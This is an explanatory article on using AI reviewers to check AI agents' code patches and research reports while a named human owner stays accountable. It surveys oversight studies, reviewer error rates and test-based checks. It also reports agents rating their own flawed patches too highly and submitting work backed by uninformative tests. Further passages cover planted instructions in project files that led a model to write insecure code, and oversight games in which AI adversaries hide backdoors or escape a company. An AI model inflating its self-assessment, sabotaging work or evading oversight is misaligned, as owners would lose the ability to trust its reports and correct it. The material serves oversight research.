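# AI reviewers for AI work: how well they judge it, and how a human owner keeps the final decision

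## The owner, the implementer and the reviewer

An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks another AI system's work, such as a code change, a research report or a data analysis, before a human accepts or rejects it. The need for these checks grows as AI produces more work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code.

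The implementer is the AI agent that produced the work. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The reviewer is the AI that checks the work and returns one of three verdicts: accept, reject or uncertain. The owner is the named human who is accountable for the work and makes the final decision to accept or reject it. A single model can be both implementer and reviewer, with a different prompt for each role. The owner has to decide how much of the checking to hand over, and on what evidence.

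### A patch that looks right

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reviewers for code, describes a patch for Django, a framework for building websites in Python. In Django, a programmer can find database records in which a field is empty by adding `__isnull=True` to the field's name. For years, Django also accepted other values in place of True or False. Ericson reported in a ticket on Django's bug tracker, *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, that such values work in simple queries but can silently break queries that join two tables. Suppose a programmer wants all sports seasons in which no games took place. The query needs an outer join, which keeps seasons without a matching game. Given a stand-in for True, Django instead builds an inner join, which drops those seasons, so the query returns no results and raises no error. The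 maintainer Mariusz Felisiak first closed the ticket, but later agreed that Django should raise an error for anything other than True or False.

The implementer in the study received this request and wrote a guard that raises an error when the value is `not in (True, False)`. It put the guard in the correct place and added a test of the requested behaviour, but the guard wrongly accepts the integer 1. *PEP 285* (van Rossum, 2002) defined Python's type for True and False as a subtype of the integers, so True equals 1 and False equals 0. Python's `in` looks for an equal value, so it treats 1 as a member of (True, False).

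Felisiak's own fix instead uses `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)` to check whether the value has the boolean type, which 1 does not. In the discussion under Ericson's ticket, Felisiak guessed that a lot of people write 1 and 0 instead of booleans. In Debian's copy of the Django source, all four queries in the test for the change pass the integer 1.

The implementer has the request, the repository and the output of its own commands. Its own test could pass only by leaving out the integers 1 and 0, so a pass would have given no information about the case that mattered. The reviewer has only what it is given, typically the request and the patch, and perhaps a log of the implementer's steps. The few changed lines look like a faithful translation of the request into Python, so to find the defect the reviewer must think of a value that appears in neither the patch nor the ticket's description. The owner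 has the patch, the implementer's summary and the reviewer's verdict, and if the verdict is accept, all three suggest that the patch is correct.

Guo and colleagues knew the patch was wrong because they ran the official tests, which they had kept from both AIs. An owner usually has no such tests and may first learn of a defect from a user.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Researchers had been studying a more general form of the owner's problem, called scalable oversight, for some years. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the ability to supervise AI systems reliably, through labels, reward signals and critiques, in a way that keeps working once those systems reach and pass broadly human-level performance. The concern behind this definition is that work may be too difficult for its supervisor to judge.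 Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work will overwhelm human oversight well before its difficulty does. An owner can know more than the implementer and still lack the time to review the work.

In 2022 no AI system broadly exceeded human ability, so nobody could directly test the oversight of one. Bowman and colleagues instead used sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task at which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model by any means except help from the experts. At the end, the experts mark the non-experts' final answers, which shows how often the non-experts settled on wrong ones. The non-experts are in the position of an owner with a stronger implementer, because they have a capable source that they cannot simply trust and no answer key.

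Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, using an existing answer key in place of the experts. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and the other from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story. Working alone, they got 57% of the MMLU questions and 49% of the QuALITY questions right. The model alone, with the best prompting the researchers tried, got 66% and 67%. Participants who could chat with the model got 75% and 77%, better than the participants or the model alone but well below the published estimates for experts of 90% and 93.5%.

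The participants were overconfident. When the researchers combined the participants' votes on MMLU, 81% of the answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right. Some participants had accepted false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and they lacked the knowledge to check them. The task was also easier than real oversight because participants learned the right answer after each question, which no owner does. The researchers left out the strongest participant in each group of five, since sandwiching requires people who don't outperform the model.

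The percentages come from a 2022 model and are out of date, but researchers still use a similar design. Guo and colleagues replaced Bowman and colleagues' non-expert participants with a smaller or older model and used the official tests as the answer key.

### When checking is easier than producing

A weak reviewer can still be useful, because judging a piece of work often takes less ability than producing it. For many mathematical problems, finding a solution seems to require searching through an enormous number of candidates, while checking a proposed solution is quick. This assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. An appendix to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning. The implementer has to find a coherent chain of deductions from the premises to a conclusion, while the reviewer only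 has to check whether the proposed chain is valid.

Factual knowledge shows a similar gap for a different reason. People recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it unaided, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same of language models. A model giving a verdict chooses among very few words, such as "true" or "false", whereas a model giving an answer must produce a long sequence in which each further word compounds the difficulty.

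The reviewer's advantage shrinks, and can reverse, when a task has many correct answers. The implementer needs to find only one of them, but the reviewer has to judge whichever one the implementer picked, including borderline cases. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) illustrates this with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone can produce a pair that is not isomorphic by drawing one graph with three lines and another with four. Confirming that an arbitrary pair is not isomorphic is much harder, and no known method is fast for every pair. (The paper calls the problem NP-hard, but no one has proved that.) A written analysis is somewhat similar, since there are many acceptable ways to do it and the reviewer can't choose the one that is easiest to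 judge.

According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the research that finds checking easier than producing compares producing a solution with checking it against a given standard, a condition the Django patch does not meet. A reviewer that must first write the standard is also producing, and can leave things out without any sign that something is missing. If the reviewer is given a test that passes in the integer 1 and expects an error, judging the patch is close to trivial. Without the test, the reviewer has to think of the integer 1 unprompted, which is the step at which the implementer failed. The paper also cites an exception to the finding that checking is easier, earlier work in which language models were better at writing test oracles (rules for deciding whether a program's output is correct) than at telling which oracles were right.

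Before relying on the idea that checking is easy, an owner should ask where the standard comes from. If the reviewer has to work out the standard, the favorable results about checking don't directly apply.

### Two errors and an abstention

A reviewer can accept defective work or reject acceptable work. It can also decline to decide. Suppose an implementer hands in 100 patches, of which 40 are defective, and the reviewer's verdicts fall out as follows (the numbers are invented):

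| The patch is in fact | Accept | Reject | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective (40) | 6 missed defects | 30 caught defects | 4 abstentions |
| Acceptable (60) | 42 correct acceptances | 12 over-rejections | 6 abstentions |

Defect catch is the share of defective work that the reviewer rejects (here 30 out of 40, or 75%). Over-rejection is the share of acceptable work that it rejects (here 12 out of 60, or 20%). Abstention is a verdict of "uncertain", which leaves the case to someone else. Guo and colleagues keep abstentions in both denominators, so a reviewer cannot raise its defect catch by answering "uncertain" whenever a defect is hard to see.

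Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer that rejects everything catches every defect, and one that accepts everything never over-rejects.

The reviewer's coverage is the share of cases it decides, here 90 out of 100. Its risk is its error rate among those cases, here 18 wrong verdicts out of 90, or 20%. A reviewer can often lower its risk by abstaining more, but someone else must then decide the cases it skips. If they all go to an owner who has no time, the owner's decisions on them may be no better than guesses.

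An owner looking at a single "accept" wants to know how likely the patch is to be defective anyway. In the table, the reviewer accepts 48 patches, and 6 of them, or one in eight, are defective. If a better implementer got only 10 patches in 100 wrong and the reviewer's rates stayed the same, about one in forty accepted patches would be defective. How much the owner should trust an "accept" therefore depends on the implementer as well as the reviewer.

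### Who answers to whom

Somebody has to answer for the patch, whatever the reviewer's error rates. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a public administration paper about the institutions of the European Union, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question that account and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences, good or bad.

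Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, although the forum need not punish anyone. Without that possibility, the actor is only supplying information. He also does not count transparency alone as accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. For example, an organisation can publish all its logs without anyone in particular examining them.

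An AI reviewer can meet a fair amount of Bovens's definition of accountability. It can give reasons for its verdict and answer follow-up questions, and the owner can judge the verdict against a test. The reasons are only claims, so the owner may need to check them too. Making the reviewer face consequences is harder. An owner can overrule it, withdraw its power to block work, or replace it with another model, but it has no licence, salary or career at stake. Bovens lists a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, so one could argue that the reviewer meets the definition to the letter. The others he lists include fines, disciplinary measures and the end of a career, though, and he notes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative judgement and adjust their behaviour beforehand. Replacing a reviewer looks more like what Bovens calls control, a broader category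 that includes orders and rules, than like accountability.

People do seem to be more careful when they may face consequences. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

The reviewer answers to the owner, and the owner answers for the result. These two relationships are easy to confuse. In the first, the owner is the forum, and the reviewer has to explain its verdict, such as why it accepted a patch. In the second, the owner is the actor and has to account for the work itself. The forum is then whoever has a claim on that work, such as an employer, a client or a court. Bovens describes chains of this kind in government, where civil servants answer to a minister and the minister answers to parliament. Like the owner,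 the minister is a forum in one relationship and an actor in the other. "The reviewer accepted it" may be a true explanation of how a defect got through, but the owner still has to answer for the work.

Bodkin and colleagues also hold that, in AI research, whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it an AI performed. They add that approval is meaningless without comprehension. Some responsible human should understand each key aspect of the work, but the owner can call on colleagues for aspects they don't understand themselves.

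One reason to name a single owner is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to a bad outcome. One person may have written the request, another configured the reviewer, and two companies supplied the models. Naming the owner in advance settles whom to ask. But Bovens also points out that the person at the top may take more blame than their part in the failure deserves. The best reply is that the owner could have refused the work, which holds only if they really had that power. If the owner of the Django patch had the time and means to have someone try the integer 1, it is fair to ask them why nobody did.

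## Giving the reviewer evidence it can check

An owner with no time to read every patch can still decide what the reviewer sees. Guo and colleagues tested how much that matters by giving the same reviewers the same patches with different evidence. They used 411 traces, each the record of an AI agent's attempt to resolve a real issue in an open-source project. A trace contains the patch, the agent's steps, the output of its commands and sometimes a closing summary.

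As with the Django patch, the researchers removed any tests the agent had added and used the project's official tests to decide whether a patch was acceptable. It had to pass the tests for the requested change without breaking anything that worked before. Only two groups of traces, 154 from GPT-5.4 and 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, contain both acceptable and defective patches. In the remaining 198, the agent submitted either a correct patch or no change, so those traces can be used to test whether a reviewer accepts good work but not whether it finds bad code.

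Of the 154 GPT-5.4 traces, 101 failed the official tests. In 76 of these, the agent left out something the issue required, such as a branch or a check. Guo and colleagues call these failures omissions. The Django patch that let the integer 1 through is an example.

Six models served as reviewers, all from an older or smaller tier than GPT-5.4. The smallest was Llama-3.1 8B, with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each reviewer voted five times on each case, and the majority decided. A tie counted as uncertain.

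### Patches, traces and unchecked notes

When Llama 8B saw only the issue and the patch, it accepted all nine omissions in a set of 32 Django traces that the researchers used to develop their methods. GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Reviewers in this condition almost never rejected a good patch, but only because they accepted nearly everything. An omission is a change the implementer didn't make, so the patch doesn't show it.

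The full trace adds testimony, meaning whatever the implementer reports about its own work, including the output of tests it chose to run. Qwen-2.5 32B caught only 17% of omissions when given the full trace, and the full trace didn't give any of the six reviewers their best balance between catching defects and over-rejecting. Testimony has some value, since the agents' own reports revealed 19 of the 24 omissions the researchers planted. But an owner who relies on such reports has to trust the implementer to be honest.

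Guo and colleagues then had a program organise the evidence into notes that listed the changed code, the requirements and work that might be missing. Nothing in these notes had been independently checked. Correct notes would be very useful. On 15 patches from which the researchers had deleted a piece of logic, naming the missing piece raised the share of defects Llama 8B caught from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's share from 53% to 100%. The researchers knew what was missing from those patches, but on real traces the program's notes about missing work were only guesses, and it produced similar ones for correct patches. With the program's notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in the development set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

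The table shows results for another 122 GPT-5.4 traces, 90 defective and 32 acceptable, which the researchers held back until they had settled their methods.

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
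| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

A reviewer that rejected patches at random would have equal catch and over-rejection rates. With unchecked notes, none of the six reviewers had a catch rate more than 10 percentage points above its over-rejection rate, and two had a catch rate below it. The reviewers differed mainly in how readily they rejected work, and they were little or no better than chance at picking which work to reject.

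### When the reviewer has the official results

The notes lack what Guo and colleagues call groundability. A disputed requirement is groundable if the reviewer can use an independent check to determine whether it holds. Such a check is called a grounded check, and the strongest one in their study is the official test suite. In one condition, they told the reviewers whether the patch had passed the suite, either with or without the unchecked notes. They chose the format for each reviewer on the development set and then kept it fixed.

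Five of the six reviewers caught a larger share of defects and wrongly rejected less good work. GPT-4.1's defect catch rate rose from 69% to 100%, and its over-rejection rate fell from 62% to 0%. Three reviewers accepted 12, 5 and 7 of the 61 correct patches from the other groups when given unchecked notes, and 49, 61 and 61 when given the official results.

Official test results are not available in real use. The perfect scores also mean less than they seem to, because the researchers used the same tests to label the patches. A reviewer given the results only needs to repeat them. Guo and colleagues therefore present this condition as an upper bound on what a reviewer could do.

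Some reviewers couldn't reliably repeat the answer. Qwen-2.5 72B still rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. In 173 of the 198 wrongful rejections the researchers examined, it had contradicted the evidence it cited, for example by claiming that tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed. Llama 8B made the same mistake on a correct patch for a PHP tool. In all five votes, it treated the issue's detailed description of the old, broken behaviour as a failing test. Guo and colleagues conclude that a program should act on a decisive result without asking a small model to read it again.

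The number of parameters did not predict quality either. With unchecked notes, Qwen3 235B caught 28% of defects and Llama 8B caught 70%, but Llama also rejected a lot of good work, so its higher figure doesn't show better judgment. With official results, the 8B model did better than the 72B one. The six models differ in more than size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### A cascade that works without official tests

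Guo and colleagues built a cascade that shows how much of the upper bound an owner can get without the official tests. The cascade is a four-step series of checks that starts with the one that uses the fewest resources and stops as soon as one gives a verdict.

1. If the patch changes nothing, reject it.
2. Run a static check, which analyses the code without running it. Reject the patch if it caused an error, for example by using a name that nothing defines.
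3. Have a model write a test from the issue and the patch, in at most three attempts. Run the test on the old code. If it doesn't fail there because the requested behaviour is missing, discard it and go to step 4. Otherwise run it on the patched code, rejecting the patch if the test fails and accepting it if the test passes.
4. Send whatever remains to Llama 8B, which votes five times and may answer "uncertain".

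Restricting the static check to errors caused by the patch kept it from rejecting two correct patches in the development set for problems that predated them. An unrelated execution error also led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches.

On 121 held-out GPT-5.4 traces, the cascade decided 89% of cases and caught 76% of defects, with an over-rejection rate of 66% and a risk of 33%. On the 59 Gemini traces, it decided 86% of cases and caught 80% of defects, with an over-rejection rate of 67% and a risk of 26%.

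These are poor results. The cascade rejected two thirds of the good work, and a third of its verdicts on the GPT-5.4 traces were wrong. Rejecting all 121 patches unread would have been wrong for only the 32 acceptable ones, or 26%. The cascade's advantage over simpler methods was in coverage. It was not significantly more accurate than a reviewer with unchecked notes on the cases both decided. The researchers describe it as a stress test and say it is not yet a reliable reviewer.

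The last step, Llama 8B, produced 19 of the cascade's 21 false rejections. Steps 1 to 3 settled 36 of the 121 cases, and Llama received the other 85, abstaining on 13. No independent checks remained by then, so the reviewer was again judging from what it was told and how the patch looked. An owner could leave out Llama's verdicts, but would then have to judge all 85 patches.

Another option is to let the reviewer gather its own evidence. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools to read, search and run code on 40 of the held-out traces. It decided 55% of them and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 46% for the cascade on the same sample. But it issued fewer than one command per trace on average, so the trial is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do if it investigated properly.

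### What a passing or failing test shows

Step 3 runs the new test on the old code because a test that passes there can't show that the patch fixed anything. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent writes a test that checks only whether the output is text, so the test would have passed before the fix too.

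To measure how often this happens, Xu and Wu recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while repairing 110 bugs and replayed each check on the original code. Of the 2,548 passing checks that could be compared, 46% carried no information about the bug. In 23.8% of the runs without feedback from the researchers, the agent submitted its patch with no better evidence than such checks. A reviewer who reads "all tests pass" in the trace of one of these runs learns almost nothing about the defect.

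Even a test that fails on the old code may not show whether a patch is correct. In the cascade, 82% of the patches that failed such a test were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. Guo and colleagues explain the difference by how little one test covers. A patch must meet every requirement, so failing one is enough to reject it, while passing a test shows only that the patch does what that test checks. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) lists several ways a wrong fix can pass a test that failed on the old code. It may suppress the symptom, fix only part of the problem, handle the test's own input as a special case, or replace the required behaviour with something else.

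About 70% of the non-empty patches in the held-out set were defective, so a failing test raised the chance of a defect only to about 82%. A passing test left the chance that a patch was acceptable unchanged at about 30%. Static checks and generated tests together decided only about twenty cases involving non-empty patches.

A failing test can also be wrong. For one Django issue, the generated test was stricter than the issue required, so it failed both the agent's patch and the project's own fix. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such errors across 619 programming tasks and 82,579 patches written by coding agents. They had newer models write test suites and ran each suite on correct and incorrect patches for the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 89% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's suites rejected 86% and accepted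 67%. The best configuration reproduced the issue and classified every patch correctly on only 9% of tasks.

The rates for Opus 5 reverse the pattern in the cascade. If 40 of 100 patches were defective, about 34 of those would fail and 6 would pass. Of the 60 acceptable patches, up to 20 would fail and the other 40 would pass. A pass would then be right about 87% of the time and a failure only about 63%.

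This is probably because Lu and colleagues tested whole suites. A suite covers more behaviour than a single test, so passing it is stronger evidence that a patch is correct, but one mistaken test is enough to fail a good patch. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's test for the web server Caddy expected an error when a certain setting was empty. Neither the issue nor the official tests required this error, and the test failed a correct patch for not producing it.

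The 82% and 30% figures depend on how many patches are defective, who wrote the tests and how much the tests cover, so an owner can't treat either figure as constant. A failing test justifies rejecting a patch when someone can trace the failure to a requirement, which is easier if the requirements are already written down.

### Writing the acceptance criteria first

An acceptance criterion is a condition that the finished work must meet. A common form in software is Given-When-Then, which names a starting situation, an action and the required result. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) uses a refund as an example: given a captured payment, when someone requests a refund of up to that amount with an identifying key, then the system pays the refund exactly once, even if the request is repeated with the same key. A programmer can turn this directly into a test that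 sends the request twice and checks that the accounts show a single refund entry.

The criteria should come before the work because a test written from existing code may only confirm what the code already does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) compared how generated tests behaved on original code and on versions with a planted fault. In three sets of comparisons, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the original. Anyone who later fixed such a fault would see a test fail and might think the fix was wrong.

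Guo and colleagues found less cause for concern about showing the patch to the model that writes the test. None of the tests they generated passed on the agent's patch but failed on the project's own fix, and tests written without access to the patch did worse. The two findings are compatible if the owner finalizes what to test before the implementer starts and has a model write the test code afterwards, when it has access to the functions it needs to call.

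*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes such a workflow. AI agents first extract a checklist of the program's features and define the tests, then write a design, and then write the code one checklist item at a time. An AI can also draft the criteria, but its draft may be fluent and still wrong for the project. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) therefore proposes that a human explicitly approve them before they become final. The owner is the natural person to do this, because the list of criteria is usually much shorter than the patch and a mistake in it would mislead both the implementer and the reviewer.

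A reviewer that asks the implementer how it met each requirement still needs to test the code. The benchmark *SWE-Clar* (2026) pairs every client requirement with a question for the agent and a set of acceptance tests. When an agent answered the question correctly, its code passed 86% to 91% of the tests, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong. A wrong answer is therefore a good reason to look more closely at the code. But for 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent answered correctly and its code still failed.

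The owner approves the criteria before the implementer starts, and someone, possibly another AI, turns as many of them as possible into tests. The tests run first on the old code, where those for new behaviour should fail, and then on the patched code. A program rejects any patch that changes nothing, causes a static error or fails a test that matches a criterion. If the tests pass, the criteria they match need little further attention, but passing them is not enough to accept the patch.

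The reviewer then judges only what is still open, such as a criterion without a test or a failure that a faulty test may have caused. It gets the patch, the check results and any context it needs, and it must be allowed to answer "uncertain". This follows the advice of Guo and colleagues, except that their cascade accepts a patch after a single passing test, a rule they kept for the experiment but do not recommend.

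### Checking a written report

A research report or data analysis has no test suite, but the reviewer can still check parts of it by tracing or recomputing figures and by comparing claims with the sources they cite.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) took 256 numbers from papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments and checked them by hand against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for the number accepts 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures, so the reviewer has to check which run produced the number.

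Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model. It finds every value in the result files that matches a number from the paper, and scores each match by how many words the file's label shares with the text around that number. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys, and certifies the original only if its score is high enough and beats every decoy. For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the program found the value under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

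Human annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. But the program certified only about a quarter of the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the others (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A certified number therefore has strong support, and an uncertified one needs a closer look but is not a reason to reject the report. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the genuine numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

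Even after tracing a number to the right run, someone has to repeat the calculation to check that it was correct. Getting the same value is not enough. Under the grading instructions in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a result is invalid if it uses the wrong group of patients, measure or denominator.

Running calculations seems to help a reviewer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could write and run code, though the difference is uncertain with so few papers.

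The reviewer has to check that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats a missing source and an unsupported claim as separate failures, and a working link rules out only the first. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. A language model made these judgements after the researchers had calibrated it by hand, and it counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true figures may be somewhat better. Still, a reviewer that only confirms that links open would miss most of the faulty citations.

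Zubeldia and colleagues also tested whether it helps to make a reviewer read the sources. Their own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the key claims. In the astrophysics papers, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while none of the other systems found more than 27%. In 15 machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 53%, and the best of the others found 60%. The researchers suggest that the models' training already covered the machine-learning literature, in which case compulsory reading helps most in fields the training covered less well. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which may account for part of its lead in astrophysics.

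### Where no check exists

A sentence can contain a correct number and still be wrong. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) reports a check of 30 statements from an AI's analysis of materials that turn heat into electricity. Twelve agreed with the records and 15 agreed only in part. In most of those 15, the numbers were right, but the records did not support an accompanying generalisation, such as "stable across all cycles". A reviewer can check such a claim by splitting it up and comparing the value for every cycle. None of the study's checks could show whether the findings were physically sound.

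Interpretations are harder to check than data. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had independent scientists evaluate 102 statements from three reports by the team's own AI research system. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature. They judged only 57.9% of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation to be accurate. No single file or source can settle an interpretation, so checking one took an expert's own analysis, which the owner had hoped to avoid.

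Even experts have no agreed test for some questions. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their benchmark because these are harder to quantify. The reliability of sources also tends to go unchecked. A report that accurately cites a bad study would pass every citation check described above. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark follows a claim from the citation to the passage and on to the reliability of the source.

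Software also has requirements that no tool can enforce, such as code that a new colleague can understand. A person has to judge whether the code meets them. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* calls such a constraint a wish, which is too dismissive, since an owner may have good reason to insist on readable code. Tests also can't show that the list of criteria is complete.

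On questions like these, the reviewer's opinion is a claim, just as the implementer's is. It may be right, and it may help the owner notice something they missed, but the reviewer's "accept" should not cover these questions. The reviewer should list them as open and leave them to the owner.

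## Choosing the reviewer: weaker, equal or different from the implementer

When no test or source can settle a question, the verdict depends on which model reviews the work. An owner can choose a weaker model than the implementer, the same model in a fresh session, a different model of about equal strength, or several reviewers together. A weak reviewer may be unable to see a defect, while a similar one may overlook the same defects as the implementer. Avoiding both problems is hard because models as capable as a strong implementer also tend to share its mistakes.

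### A weaker reviewer

A weaker model usually costs less to run. An owner who fears that a strong model might deliberately sabotage its work may also prefer that an older model check it, because they have more reason to trust the older one. The reviewer's ability also matters less when a test has already settled the verdict, as it did for the smallest reviewer in Guo and colleagues' study.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which an adversary tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In the Elo system, which comes from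 chess, a player rated d points below an opponent should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of their games, so a player 400 points below should win one game in eleven.

The researchers also rated the models within each game, once as overseer and once as adversary. They fitted lines that predict these ratings from general ability and used the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an adversary 400 points stronger.

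| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a malfunction that the adversary hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate gets 50% by guessing, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows, but Debate levels off near 50%.

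These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps, from 1 to 20, that gave the best odds, so by these estimates a single weak overseer could do no better.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to reviewing a patch. The adversary's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's hardly rose. But stronger adversaries were no better at hiding working backdoors; they just produced them more often. The 10% also looks pessimistic compared with the games themselves, in which even the strongest adversaries did not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers.

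All four games involve an opponent who is trying to win. An ordinary implementer makes mistakes without trying to hide them, so an owner can't use the figures to predict how many honest mistakes a weaker reviewer will miss. The figures are more useful to an owner who worries about sabotage, and they suggest that such an owner shouldn't rely on a much weaker model alone.

A reviewer can also become the weaker model because the owner upgrades the implementer. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with three fairly small models trained as judges. A judge saw two answers to an olympiad-style maths problem, both from the same model, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers trained the judges on answers from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and tested them on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to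 50%. They tried three training methods on each judge, and all nine combinations did worse on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Wrong answers from a stronger model may be harder to spot, so this drop doesn't prove that the training was out of date. A second comparison gives better evidence because it tests both sets of judges on the same answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on such answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. On the weaker models' answers, they scored at most 3.3 points lower, and in some cases higher.

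An owner who has trained a reviewer on past work should expect to retrain it when the implementer changes. Most owners prompt a general model instead, and Singh and colleagues did not test how well prompted judges assess a stronger implementer's work. A prompted reviewer's good record on last year's implementer is still only weak evidence that it will judge this year's well.

### The same model in a fresh session

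If the reviewer uses the same model as the implementer, it is no weaker than the implementer, and the owner doesn't need a second supplier. The easiest way to do this, but also the worst, is to ask the implementer whether its work is correct once it has finished.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and then rate the patches' correctness from 0 to 10. When the model rated its patch in a new conversation, where the patch was presented as supplied by the user, a randomly chosen working patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model wrote the patch and then rated it in a follow-up in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single response.

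The ratings rose most for incorrect patches, the ones a reviewer has to catch. In one setting, the researchers planted instructions in the project's files that led the model to write insecure code. The model was then five times as likely to approve that code if the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

The bias appeared when the patch was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. Merely telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. An owner can easily avoid it by giving the model the patch in a new session.

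The 99% is surprisingly high, given that Guo and colleagues' reviewers accepted nearly everything when they saw only the issue and the patch. Those reviewers were weaker than the implementer, and Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in a single step, which may have left more obvious failures. The drop from 99% is therefore better evidence than the 99% itself.

A fresh session has a less certain effect on how many specific errors a reviewer finds. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the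 original session, but not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. Song at first reported an advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be confirmed as the model's own output.

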